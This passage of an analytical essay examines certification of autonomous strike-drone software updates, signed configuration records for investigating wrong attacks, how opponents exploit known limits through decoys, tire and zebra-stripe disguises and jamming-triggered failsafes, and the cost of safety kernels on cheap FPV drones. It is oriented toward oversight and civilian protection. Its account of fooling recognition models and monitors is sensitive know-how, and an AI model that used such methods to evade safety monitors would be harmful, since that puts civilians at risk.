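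The objection is easiest to judge by assuming the worst possible update, one that accepts every vehicle as a target, with no second check. In the town with 2,000 civilian vehicles and 5 armored ones, a drone that attacked the first vehicle it met would hit a civilian one 99.8 percent of the time. Over the evacuated strip, with 20 abandoned civilian vehicles and the same 5 targets, it would do so 80 percent of the time. If the strip is really empty of people, a mistake there destroys a car, while a mistake in the town may kill a family. Abandoned cars are still civilian objects that nobody may deliberately attack, so the army needs a working model even over the strip. But a commander could reasonably accept a small and uncertain risk of hitting one by mistake.

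Certifying the envelope once is therefore defensible only where the limits alone would keep people safe from a faulty update. This excludes inhabited areas, where people's safety depends on the recognition model. A frozen second model reduces this dependence, but its own errors limit how much.

Supporters can reply that delay also gets people killed. If an update would halve the number of wrong attacks, every flight with the old version during a three-month approval carries the higher risk. This is a good reason to make approval fast, but not to release the update untested. Nobody knows whether a version is better until it has been tested, and in the meantime the commander can keep the drone away from places where its errors would kill civilians.

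An army can combine both positions by tying the permitted area to the evidence for each version. A new model would start on evacuated ground only. After it passed the replay tests and some live flights, the safety office could permit it in areas with light civilian traffic. Most of an inhabited city would probably remain closed to autonomous search, because even 2,995 error-free flights would be little evidence of how the model performs on streets unlike those in the tests. The office could approve navigation and radio updates much faster, as long as measurements showed that the declared assumptions still held. A large part of the software could then "change freely", but not the part that chooses targets near civilians.

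### What armies do now

Ukraine's defense ministry clears new drones for purchase and use by the armed forces through a procedure called codification. Public descriptions of codification concern the product as a whole and do not mention separate approval for each recognition model. Developers and military units probably decide on most software updates between themselves, given how quickly they retrain models and exchange feedback.

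At the Geneva talks, Ukraine supported stricter rules. Its delegate defended the separate clause on modified weapons as an important safeguard against misuse and called weapons review "an emerging standard of international law". He also said that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no effective review procedure, while some states outside it do, but he did not say which group Ukraine belongs to. His statement is not evidence of how Ukrainian units approve software, because a state can sincerely want such a rule and still find it hard to follow during a war.

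The United States rejected the international clause but has more detailed rules on paper. Its directive requires tests after changes, and Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 required that AI fielded by the national security agencies be reliable and controllable under rigorous testing. None of this shows how long the Pentagon takes to approve a retrained targeting model or how many it has turned down.

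The Pentagon has a procedure for ordinary software that resembles envelope certification. Since 2022, it has let some teams release new versions without a new security authorization each time, once it has approved their tools, monitoring and cyber defenses. The procedure covers protection against hackers, not the choice of targets, but it shows that a large military bureaucracy can approve a process instead of every release.

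There is even less public evidence about Russia. The group that modifies radio and flight software distributes at least some of it through Telegram, which suggests no central office approves each version before soldiers install it. The army may have a stricter procedure for the computers in the Molniya, but no published account describes one.

Many armies do most of their checks when they buy a weapon. A SIPRI briefing listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) describes procurement as the phase in which states carry out legal reviews and assurance. The example drone would receive 17 updates in the year after purchase. Before signing the contract, a buyer therefore has to negotiate the right to test and refuse later versions.

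This is harder for states that import their drones. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, stated in Geneva that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. A foreign buyer may therefore receive only the finished program, without knowing what the developers changed or which images they trained it on. The buyer can still fly the drone, replay its own footage through the model and measure whether the declared assumptions hold. If the supplier also refuses to say which assumptions an update affects, the buyer should treat every update as affecting all of them.

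## Recording which software flew and what it sensed

A buyer may have tested and approved version 14 of the guidance software and still not know whether that version was on the drone that hit a bus. To find out, an investigator needs a *configuration record*, which lists the exact software version, recognition model and parameters loaded for one flight. The CCW text adopted in September 2026 no longer mentions traceability, according to Human Rights Watch, so an army that wants such records has to require them itself. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included a requirement that states have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations, but did not specify what evidence the investigators should have.

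### What an investigator needs

Suppose the example drone attacks a bus in the ninth minute of its search. The crew may have loaded the wrong boundary, jamming may have corrupted its position data, or the latest update may have changed what the recognition model accepts. The monitor may also have failed, or the commander may have approved an area with bus traffic. An investigator needs several records to tell these causes apart.

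| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Software and model versions | Had anyone tested this combination? |
| Parameters and limits loaded | Where was the boundary, and was the 720-second limit active? |
| Mission orders | What did the commander approve, and what did he know about the area? |
| Camera pictures and position data before the attack | What was in front of the drone, and was the drone where it calculated? |
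| The monitor's decisions | Which checks passed, and on what values? |

The monitor should record every check, whether it passes or fails. If it recorded only failures, an empty log could mean either that the drone obeyed its limits or that the monitor was not running. At ten checks a second and 32 bytes per check, a 12-minute search produces only about 230 kB of data.

### Why a version name is not enough

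A version name identifies what the developers released, but crews can edit the settings without changing the name, as some units do with failsafes. If two drones are running "version 14", one could have a search limit of 12 minutes and the other a limit of 40.

A *cryptographic hash* is a number calculated from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however long the file is. Changing one character in the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An investigator who has the hash from a flight can therefore find the matching file by hashing the archived ones.

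The configuration record should contain separate hashes for the flight software, the guidance software, the recognition model, the settings and the limits. A single hash of everything would show that something had changed, but not which component.

A hash is useless if nobody kept the file, because no one can reconstruct a file from its hash. Archiving the files takes little storage. If each recognition model takes up 100 MB, a year's 17 updates need 1.7 GB. The settings and limits need a copy for every flight, but these files are small.

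The safety kernel should read the files and calculate their hashes itself when the drone powers up, because an altered version of the guidance software could report the hash of the approved version. The kernel therefore needs access to the main computer's storage.

### What open-source autopilots log by default

According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, a PX4 log can hold identifiers for the software build and the individual vehicle, along with the type of circuit board. It also holds the parameter values at the start of logging and any later changes. PX4's documentation gives a shortened Git hash as an example of a build identifier. Git is a system for tracking changes to source code, and the hash does not cover edits that someone compiled without saving them in Git.

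According to ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages*, ArduPilot records similar information, including the Git identifier and board number. By default, it creates a log after someone first arms the motors. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* lists mission commands, flight mode changes and failsafe triggers among the log's contents. An investigator could see whether and when the drone breached an altitude limit, a circular fence or a polygon fence.

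These logs cover the flight controller. The recognition model usually runs on a second computer, so an army would have to add the model's hash, its labels and the camera images to the record. PX4 lets developers log additional data.

Storage can run out before the attack. PX4's *Logging* gives a default rate of about 50 kB per second, or 36 MB for a 12-minute search. An SD card can hold that, but some ArduPilot boards have only a memory chip, typically 16 MB, which would fill in just over five minutes at PX4's rate. ArduPilot then overwrites the oldest log, or stops recording if the current log is the only one on the chip. In that case, the record would end several minutes before the drone reached the bus.

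Small FPV drones may record even less. An older edition of Betaflight's *Blackbox flight data recorder* describes logging to an external recorder, an SD card or a memory chip that only some flight controllers have. Users can also switch off ArduPilot's logging. A specification should therefore require the monitor to keep the charge unarmed if the recorder is not working at launch.

A PX4 log remains readable after a flight ends suddenly, because software that reads the log discards the last, unfinished message and keeps the rest. Many SD cards pause for several hundred milliseconds while writing, so data from the final moments may not be saved. At 25 m/s, a drone travels 7.5 meters during a 300-millisecond pause, and it will have chosen its target well before that stretch.

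### A weapon that destroys its own recorder

The harder problem is that a successful attack usually destroys the card along with the drone. Auterion's *Flight logging* describes an onboard computer that stores the flight controller's logs by default, but that copy is on the same drone. The record therefore has to leave the drone, survive the explosion, or be made before launch.

Sending everything by radio is unrealistic. Twelve minutes of video at 2 Mbit/s is 180 MB, which would take 40 hours to send over a slow link of 10 kbit/s. PX4 can transmit its ordinary log during the flight, but this requires a link of about 50 kB per second, and its documentation gives Wi-Fi as an example.

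A signed summary could fit into about 1 kB. Five SHA-256 hashes take 160 bytes and a typical modern digital signature takes 64, which leaves almost 800 bytes for the drone's identity, its position, the time, the target's label and the monitor's last decisions. The slow link could send this in 0.8 seconds, while the last 500 meters of the approach take 20 seconds. The drone could also add a 10 kB picture of the target, which would take another 8 seconds to send and would probably be more useful to an investigator than the label.

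| Place of the record | What it can contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, made at loading | Hashes, settings, limits, mission orders | Nothing about the flight itself |
| Short message before impact | Hashes, last position, target label, monitor's decisions, perhaps one picture | Needs a radio link |
| Protected memory on the drone | Everything, including video | Someone has to recover it intact |

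Jamming can block the message, and some drones carry no transmitter. Protected memory does not need a link, but even an airliner's heavy, expensive flight recorder is designed to withstand crashes and fires, not an explosive charge a few centimeters away. A memory chip in the tail of a $500 drone might survive some attacks. It would survive more often when the charge had not exploded, so its data would be more useful for investigating failed attacks than successful ones.

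If the message arrived in 40 percent of attacks and investigators independently recovered the memory in 10 percent, they would have at least one of the two in 46 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.9). In the other 54 percent, they would have only the ground record. A ground record should therefore be compulsory for every flight, and the station that loads the limits should create it automatically. If the crew reloads anything afterwards, the safety kernel should prevent the charge from being armed until the station has made a new record.

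### Evidence from recovered drones

In 2014, South Korean and American investigators read the memory of three small drones that had crashed in South Korea and found coordinates for launch and return points in North Korea. The memory was intact because these were reconnaissance drones without explosives. Reading a drone's launch and return points from its memory is much easier than explaining a decision by recognition software.

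A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating fighters in Libya. Photographs of wreckage could show which model was used, but not whether it had selected a target on its own, because an operator can also control a Kargu-2. Outsiders would have needed a log or a witness to the launch to determine that.

The unencrypted computer from the Zaporizhzhia strike falls between these cases. The target classes that Ukrainian experts say they found in its code do not show which object the drone selected on that flight. An investigator would also need the last camera pictures, the label and the settings. To let others check the findings, the experts could publish hashes of the recovered files and give copies of the files to an independent laboratory. The hashes would prove that the laboratory received the same files, but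 not that the files came from the wreck, so the experts would also have to document who has held the computer since its recovery.

### What Ukraine's strike videos show

Ukraine already collects evidence about its drone strikes on a large scale. Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange the points for equipment. In June 2026 they logged 200,218 confirmed results in DELTA, the army's digital battlefield system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). The total includes enemy drones they shot down.

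Each result needs a video, and a fund at the Ministry of Digital Transformation verifies the result, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026). The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes analysts in Kyiv who check thousands of hits a day and classify each as "hit" or "destroyed". In *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, Mykhailo Fedorov said the videos show which targets the units hit, where, and with which drones.

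Such footage can correct a false account of a strike. Bellini (2026) reports in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* that Russian military channels celebrated one attack as the elimination of enemy forces, until independent monitors realized that the FPV drone had targeted a young civilian.

A video shows much less about the software. Footage described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) ends in a flash and then static. Until then, an approach by a skilled pilot can look the same as one by terminal guidance. Even if the picture includes a rectangle around the target, a viewer cannot tell which version of the model drew it, which limits were active or whether the monitor was working. Similarly, the footage of the Lancet-3 that swerved into debris shows the error but not its cause.

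The collection also probably underrepresents mistakes. Units upload videos to earn points, and a crew that has hit a civilian car gains nothing by submitting the evidence. A drone without a radio link sends no video, so another drone has to film the strike. These gaps matter to developers because the verified videos also serve as training data for AI models, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026).

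Ukraine has a system that could also hold configuration records. In early 2026, a DELTA module called Mission Control replaced paper reports on drone missions. Crews enter the type of drone, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The trade publication Aeronaut.media reports that the system also receives flight data and records signal loss and jamming. The published lists of what it records do not mention software versions or model hashes. Adding a 1 kB record for each of two million flights a month would take 2 GB a month, very little for a system that carries more than 75,000 video streams a day.

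### Who can read the record, and who can lose it

Soldiers have good reason to worry about captured logs, because a log may contain the launch point, the route and pictures of earlier targets, and the enemy often reaches the wreck first. Storing less on the drone reduces the risk. The launch point, for example, can stay in the ground record, since the drone does not need to store it.

Encryption can protect the rest. PX4's *Log Encryption* explains that the autopilot can create a new key for each log and encrypt that key with a public key. Only someone with the matching private key, which stays off the drone, can unlock the log. The feature is off by default and requires a custom build of PX4. Encryption does not prove that a log is genuine, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a false one. In the forum thread *Does PX4 support log encryption?*, a user asked for signatures or hashes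 to guard against tampering, as well as encryption. A strike drone needs both, and each drone should have its own signing key so that an enemy who captures one cannot forge records for the others.

Encryption hinders outside investigators. If the Zaporizhzhia computer had been encrypted, Ukrainian experts would probably have learned little from it, and Russia would have decided whether anyone could read its contents. As armies encrypt more of their drones, investigators will depend more on records that the attacking state holds.

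Crews who fear that the record will be used to prosecute them could switch off the recorder or lose the file. The record can also clear them, for example by proving that they loaded the approved limits and the software made the mistake. An army could separate safety investigations, which look for faults to fix, from disciplinary ones, but it cannot promise immunity for war crimes. Sending the ground record automatically to an office outside the unit is a more reliable safeguard, because the crew can then neither edit nor delete it. Ukraine's verification fund is outside the units whose strikes it checks, although it belongs to the same government.

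Governments also withhold records. Ukrainian drone makers told the news outlet RBC-Ukraine that publicly confirming a strike can reveal tactics, equipment and how commanders make decisions. This justifies delaying publication, but not deleting the evidence. A fixed retention period prevents a government from deleting records as soon as someone makes an allegation. Storage costs don't justify a short period, since the full video of 18,250 flights, or 50 a day for a year, takes only about 3.3 TB.

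A government could also add a long random number to each day's records and give a neutral body the hash of the result. The random number would prevent anyone from guessing the records' contents from the hash. The neutral body would learn nothing about the strikes, but the government could not later alter a record without being found out. No technical measure can prevent the government from refusing to release the records.

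### Explaining the attack on the bus

Suppose investigators have every record of the attack on the bus. The drone was 300 meters inside its boundary and 510 seconds into the search, and both limits were active. The recognition model labeled the bus an armored vehicle, and the monitor allowed the charge to arm. The monitor enforced the limits correctly on the values it received.

Those values may have been wrong, for example because of a false satellite signal, so the investigators should compare the camera pictures with a map.

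The investigators can then run the same pictures through archived versions of the model. If version 13 labels the vehicle a bus and version 14 labels it an armored vehicle, the update changed the result. The developers can add the pictures to their tests, and the army can keep version 14 away from roads with buses. The investigators would still not know why version 14 mislabeled the bus. They can cover parts of the picture and see when the label changes, which may suggest that the roof or the shadow caused the error. But this shows how the model responds to altered pictures and does not give a rule for predicting its next mistake.

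The log also can't establish who is legally responsible. It can prove that the commander approved the area at 14:05 and that the crew loaded version 14. Whether the commander should have expected a bus depends on what he knew about the road and what others had told him about the model. If the developers knew that version 14 confused buses with armored vehicles and did not warn him, their emails may be more important evidence than the drone's records.

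## What an opponent gains from a known limit

An enemy who recovers a drone can learn from it how other drones of the same type will behave. If they all search for 12 minutes, avoid the same places and react the same way to a lost signal, the enemy can plan around that. Hard limits are more exposed to this than guidance software, because the software changes every few weeks while a limit may stay the same for years.

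### What wrecks and repeated flights reveal

Both sides take captured drones apart. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Ukrainian commander's analysis of a Russian FPV drone with automatic terminal guidance, which Ukrainian jamming had brought down before it locked onto a target. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces dismantled an American-made Hornet and got the hardware but not the software. That account is Ukrainian, and Russian engineers who had read the software would have good reason not to disclose it.

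Encryption can protect a limit stored in a drone's memory, but it cannot hide what the drone does in the air. Suppose commanders choose each drone's search time at random between 4 and 12 minutes. An observer who times n complete searches will find that the longest lasts, on average,

4 + 8·n/(n + 1) minutes

After nine flights, this is already 11.2 minutes. Observers often can't tell when a search began or why it ended, so they would need more flights. But an army that launches dozens of these drones a day can't keep their maximum search time secret for long.

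### Waiting until the search ends

A truck driver who knows that the drone overhead can search for at most 12 minutes can stay under cover for that long and then drive on. No public report seems to document anyone doing this to a drone with a search limit, so nobody can say how much such limits weaken an army. Drivers can already wait for a drone's battery to run out, so a time limit gives them an extra advantage only if it is shorter than the battery life.

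The army can launch the next drone as the previous one's time runs out. Covering a road for an hour would take five of the example drones, or $2,500. If the commander checks the area again before each launch, his information is never much older than the length of one search. If he launches all five after only one check, he has in effect ordered a 60-minute search, even though every drone obeys its limit.

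### A refuge across the border

The best-documented refuge resulted from a political limit, not a programmed one. Until late May 2024, the United States did not allow Ukraine to strike Russian territory with American weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *Putin's Safe Space* (2024) reports that Russia gathered roughly 50,000 troops in three border regions before it attacked the Kharkiv region that month. Ukraine's American rocket artillery could have reached assembly areas in those regions. Russian aircraft also released glide bombs without leaving Russian airspace. The bombs fly 40 to 60 km, and the city of Kharkiv is 40 km from the border.

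The institute was arguing for an end to the ban, and Russia would have assembled its troops on its own territory anyway. But the ban made doing so much safer.

Washington then allowed strikes up to about 20 km inside Russia near Kharkiv. ABC News' *As U.S.-supplied weapons show impact inside Russia* quotes a Ukrainian member of parliament who complained that airfields were still out of reach. The Institute for the Study of War calculated that the change had exposed at most 16 percent of the ground refuge to strikes, according to Euromaidan Press (2024).

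In August 2024, an unnamed American official said that Russia had moved 90 percent of its glide-bomb aircraft away from airfields that Western missiles could reach. The administration cited this as a reason not to loosen the limit further. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 24, 2024* (2024) objected that much other military infrastructure was still in the excluded area. Both may be right, since an army can move aircraft in a day but not ammunition depots. If so, an army that hesitates for months before opening an excluded area to attack may find that its opponent has already moved the most valuable targets.

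A limit on autonomous search would give an enemy less refuge than the American ban did, because the ban covered every American weapon. Where autonomous search is forbidden in a village, forces could still attack it with a piloted drone or artillery, if the attack is lawful. The enemy gains most where jamming is so strong that only autonomous drones get through.

### Soldiers among civilians

An enemy can also shelter in legally protected places. In September 2022, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Russian military trucks inside turbine halls at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Their presence is well established but doesn't prove Russia's motive. There appears to be no documented case of troops choosing a position because of a limit programmed into a drone.

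The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law distinguishes active shielding (moving civilians close to a military target) from passive shielding (moving the target close to civilians). Both are unlawful when the purpose is to protect the target. An army truck on a road that civilians also use is not in itself shielding, but armies must avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas as far as feasible.

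Bouchié de Belle explains in *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* that the ban on human shields is absolute, but that an attacker keeps his obligations even when the other side violates it. The shields are civilians, so he may not aim at them and must count them when he weighs the expected harm against the military advantage. She applies this even to people who volunteer as shields. Other lawyers argue that volunteers are taking a direct part in the fighting and lose their protection while they do so. A drone's camera cannot distinguish a volunteer from a hostage, so an autonomous weapon would have to treat both as civilians whichever view is right.

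If the enemy parks a rocket launcher beside a school in an area closed to autonomous search, the limit protects the launcher as well as the children. Opening the area would take away the children's protection because of something enemy soldiers did. Attacking the launcher may still be lawful, but someone has to judge that particular attack, and the weapon used should preferably be one that a person can still call off.

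### Decoys, tires and stripes

An opponent can defeat a limit on target class by using a decoy to make the weapon attack something worthless, or a disguise to make it fail to attack a real target.

The decoys with the best evidence of success deceived people. In 2022, Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, that looked real on the cameras of Russian reconnaissance drones. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* reports an anonymous Ukrainian official's claim that the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) quotes an American diplomat as saying that Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The extra hits could have been on decoys, but Russia may also have invented some of them.

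Decoys can imitate physical signatures too, so even a whitelist based on them can let a fake target pass. Russia sends cheap foam and wooden drones with a lens that makes them reflect radar as strongly as an armed drone. By November 2024, unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones it launched at Ukraine, according to ABC News' *Operation False Target*.

There is more evidence that armies use disguises than that the disguises work. Satellite images from 2023 show tires on the wings of Russian bombers, nearly two years before Operation Spiderweb. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tires make it hard for many vision models to recognize a plane, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Her informed opinion supports the idea that disguises work, but she did not cite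 a missile that had missed.

In mid-2026, Russian trucks appeared with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, who led the 2012 demonstration with false GPS signals, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes could work because the trucks no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that a pro-war Russian channel doubted the stripes would work. Brave1, a Ukrainian defense technology program, told RFE/RL only that Ukraine was adapting and that a human authorizes every strike. Humphreys also said that a human can easily see through the disguise, so it should achieve little where a person chooses the target.

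The latest reports, from November 2026, describe uniformed dummies and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* cites a Ukrainian Telegram channel for the idea that they are meant to fool AI drones. There is no reliable data on whether they work, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, also presents the effect on automated recognition as a hypothesis. His caution is credible because he has a commercial interest in claiming more.

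His prices suggest that exhausting a supply of cheap drones with decoys is hard. An inflatable armored vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while an FPV drone costs about $400 without its sensor and charge. Even the cheapest decoy would have to draw 25 such drones to pay for itself, unless it also saved a real tank.

### How a disguise endangers other people

In the earlier example of a town with 2,000 civilian vehicles and 5 armored ones, the recognition model accepted on average 4.5 armored vehicles and 2 civilian ones. If new paint cuts the model's detection rate for armored vehicles from 90 to 30 percent, it accepts on average only 1.5 armored vehicles but still 2 civilian ones. If the drone attacks the first vehicle it accepts, its chance of hitting a civilian one rises from about 28 to 54 percent, although nobody has changed the drone or its whitelist.

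Developers can retrain the model, but Humphreys expects this to take thousands of pictures of the new paint, and the enemy can then change the pattern again. Moore described the same problem with tires, where six months of work on a model could be useless the next day. A three-week update cycle is much faster than six months, but still slower than repainting. A frozen second model would fall even further behind.

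Developers could also train the model to accept a wider range of shapes and colors, which would make it harder to deceive but could also lead it to accept more civilian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy warned RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. The safety office should therefore keep the maximum rate of false acceptances fixed, even if more disguised tanks escape.

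### Provoking a failsafe

In the summer of 2024, a Ukrainian unit called Signum began ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with FPV drones that carried no explosive. The collision made the Russian drone open its parachute, so soldiers could collect it intact. One operator says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Blinding the Russians' eyes in the skies* (2024) that his unit got about three drones this way. The Russians then added a device that kept the parachute closed, and Signum switched to explosives. This is one man's account, though his claims are modest. Blocking the parachute also removed the protection it gave people below from a falling drone.

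An opponent can trigger a drone's link-loss reaction by jamming it. A Ukrainian officer told the magazine Coffee or Die that he and two soldiers crossed no man's land at night to recover a drone that jamming had forced down on the Russian side. This is a single anecdote, but GAO's *Counter-Drone Technologies* also lists a forced landing among the effects of jamming.

One countermeasure is to make a drone's reaction to jamming less predictable. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that, according to the company, can either return home or use its camera to fly on through the jamming. A strike drone's flight path can vary in this way as long as the rule for arming the charge stays fixed.

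Designers should also consider that an enemy may trigger the monitor's reaction on purpose. If the monitor withholds arming whenever the position is unreliable, a jammer can protect the vehicles around it, but no civilian gets hurt. If the monitor instead destroyed the weapon, the enemy could cause explosions over places nobody had chosen by jamming the signal. An irreversible reaction should therefore depend on something the enemy cannot influence from a distance, such as the monitor's own clock, and never on a lost signal alone.

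### Public ceilings and secret values

Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. Hard limits can work in a similar way. An army can publish how the monitor works and the longest search any drone may make, while keeping each mission's boundary and search time secret. A captured drone may reveal the values for its own flight, but these are of little use for predicting the values for the next flight.

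Suppose the public ceiling on search time is 12 minutes and commanders set each search at random between 4 and 12 minutes. A cautious driver still has to wait the full 12 minutes, even if the search lasts only 4. If he leaves after 8 minutes, there is a 50 percent chance that the drone is still searching. The army loses little by publishing the ceiling, since the enemy would soon work it out by watching.

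Secrecy helps much less with the other limits. Everyone knows where the hospital is and that the law protects it. The enemy can infer the target class from what the drones hit and test a failsafe by jamming.

American policy in mid-2024 came close to having a limit that was publicly known but whose exact value was not disclosed. When reporters asked how far Ukraine could strike into Russia, a US defense official used phrases such as "limited" and "just across the border", according to Defense News (2024). Russian commanders may have had to guess the limit, but there is no evidence that the uncertainty changed what they did. Outsiders could not judge whether a particular strike was within the limit.

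Civilians face the same difficulty with a secret search time, because a commander can set it to the maximum on every flight without anyone outside noticing. The safety office therefore has to choose a maximum that would be acceptable even if every commander used it on every flight.

### Who pays, and whether limits loosen

If an opponent saves one target in five by exploiting a limit, the attacking army needs 25 percent more flights for the same number of hits (1/0.8 = 1.25). The extra flights are affordable with $500 drones, but a tank that escapes may kill soldiers the same day. GCSP's *Addressing the use of human shield* describes the choice an attacker faces when the enemy hides behind civilians. If he strikes, civilians may die, and if he refrains, his own troops may face more danger. Either way, most of the harm falls on people other than those who exploited the limit.

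A limit may also harm people other than those who set it. Washington set the limit, but its consequences fell on people in the Kharkiv region. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that, in May 2024, Russian aircraft could reach at least 869 settlements there with glide bombs from inside Russia.

This pressure seems to loosen limits. In November 2024, President Biden authorized strikes inside Russia with long-range American weapons, about six months after he first eased limits on strikes there. The Soufan Center's *Storm Shadows Over Russia* (2024) notes that Ukraine was also to receive American anti-personnel mines, which the 2022 policy had restricted to Korea. The Russian parachute and motor cut-off also disappeared after the enemy learned to exploit them.

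The most important example is the need for a live link to a pilot. Ukrainian developers removed this requirement for the last stretch of many attacks because of jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away without AI-assisted targeting. By June 2026, a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones could lock onto targets without a link, so Euromaidan Press (2026) concluded that a $1.5 million jammer had "nothing left to break". However, the pilot cannot call off an attack once the link is gone.

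These cases don't show how often limits are loosened, because cases where a limit is kept under such pressure rarely make the news. The American decisions also had other causes. Still, a safety office should expect requests to loosen a limit and decide in advance what would justify doing so. If it closed a village to autonomous search because 300 people lived there, it can reopen the village once they have left, but the arrival of enemy tanks is not a sufficient reason while they are still there.

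## The cost of limits on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars

A manufacturer may leave a limit out from the start because of its cost. A $10 processor for the safety kernel would barely change the price of a large missile, but it adds 2 percent to the price of the example drone. Certification and needless interventions can cost far more than the processor. The cost per drone depends mainly on how many drones share the same certified design.

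### Prices of drones and guidance modules

In April 2026, a 10-inch FPV drone in Ukraine cost between 10,000 and 35,000 hryvnias (about $230 to $800), according to *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (Koval, 2026). BlueBird Tech, the manufacturer Koval interviewed, prices its own 10-inch drone at about $360. It estimates that a comparable American drone costs around $5,000, partly because American makers avoid Chinese parts and expect higher profits. According to UNITED24 Media, the makers price a Vyriy-10 fitted with the TFL-1 guidance module at $448.

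Reports differ on the price of the TFL-1 module. In November 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported a price of $50 to $100. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) reported in August that the cheapest version cost $150. The price may have risen, or the reports may refer to different versions. RBC-Ukraine also reports that the module costs less than 10 percent of the price of a typical FPV drone, but even $50 would be 14 percent of BlueBird's price.

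Units pay for the guidance module because they expect more hits. The companies claim two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money, although Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. One pilot told RBC-Ukraine that roughly half of his brigade's first 20 strikes succeeded. A safety kernel would probably be cheaper than the module, but it is harder to sell because a buyer who cares only about hits gains nothing from it.

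### How many drones each maker builds

Ukraine has the capacity to produce more than 8 million FPV drones a year at over 160 companies, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that more than 500 companies actually produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The higher number of companies probably includes makers of other types of drones.

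In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In November 2025, the Kyiv School of Economics had put Ukraine's capacity at the same 10 million, so Zelensky may also have meant capacity. The figures for orders are clearer. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). By October, the year's contracts for FPV drones were 54 percent higher than those for all of 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026).

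Eight million drones divided among 160 companies is an average of 50,000 each, and 4.5 million among 500 is 9,000. If a few large companies build most of the drones, many small ones must build far fewer than either average.

American production runs are shorter and prices are higher. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes a plan to buy 30,000 strike drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each, then move in stages to buying 150,000 drones from five companies at $2,300 each. The average order per company would rise from 2,500 drones to 30,000.

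### Four costs of a limit

The table uses invented figures for the example drone. It assumes that each design stays in production for one year, that certifying the safety kernel costs $2 million, and that checking each of the year's 17 updates costs $20,000. It also assumes that the monitor wrongly stops 5 percent of flights and that the drone is lost each time.

| Cost per drone | 100,000 drones | 2,000 drones |
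|---|---|---|
| Added processor | $10 | $10 |
| Design and certification | $20 | $1,000 |
| Checks at each update | $3.40 | $170 |
| Drones lost to needless interventions | $25 | $25 |
| Total | $58.40 | $1,205 |

The limit costs about 12 percent of the drone's price in the large series and more than twice the drone's price in the small series. To keep certification below $25 a drone, a manufacturer would have to build at least 80,000 of the same design.

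The $10 processor can enforce limits on area and time, but it can't run a frozen recognition model that enforces the whitelist. Unless that model shares the main computer, its hardware could add $50 to $150, or 10 to 30 percent of the drone's price, judging by the price of the TFL-1.

A real figure to compare with the invented certification cost comes from the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap strike drones. In April 2026, the program valued a safety review for drone warheads at about $500,000 per vendor, not counting test hardware. That works out to about $8 per warhead for 60,000 warheads, but $250 for 2,000. The review covers the safety of the explosive, so proving that a drone also obeys limits on area and time would cost extra.

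The review takes about 45 days, which is longer than two of the example drone's update cycles. Repeating it for all 17 updates would cost $8.5 million a year. This is the financial reason for keeping the safety kernel on a separate processor, so that most updates need only a short check.

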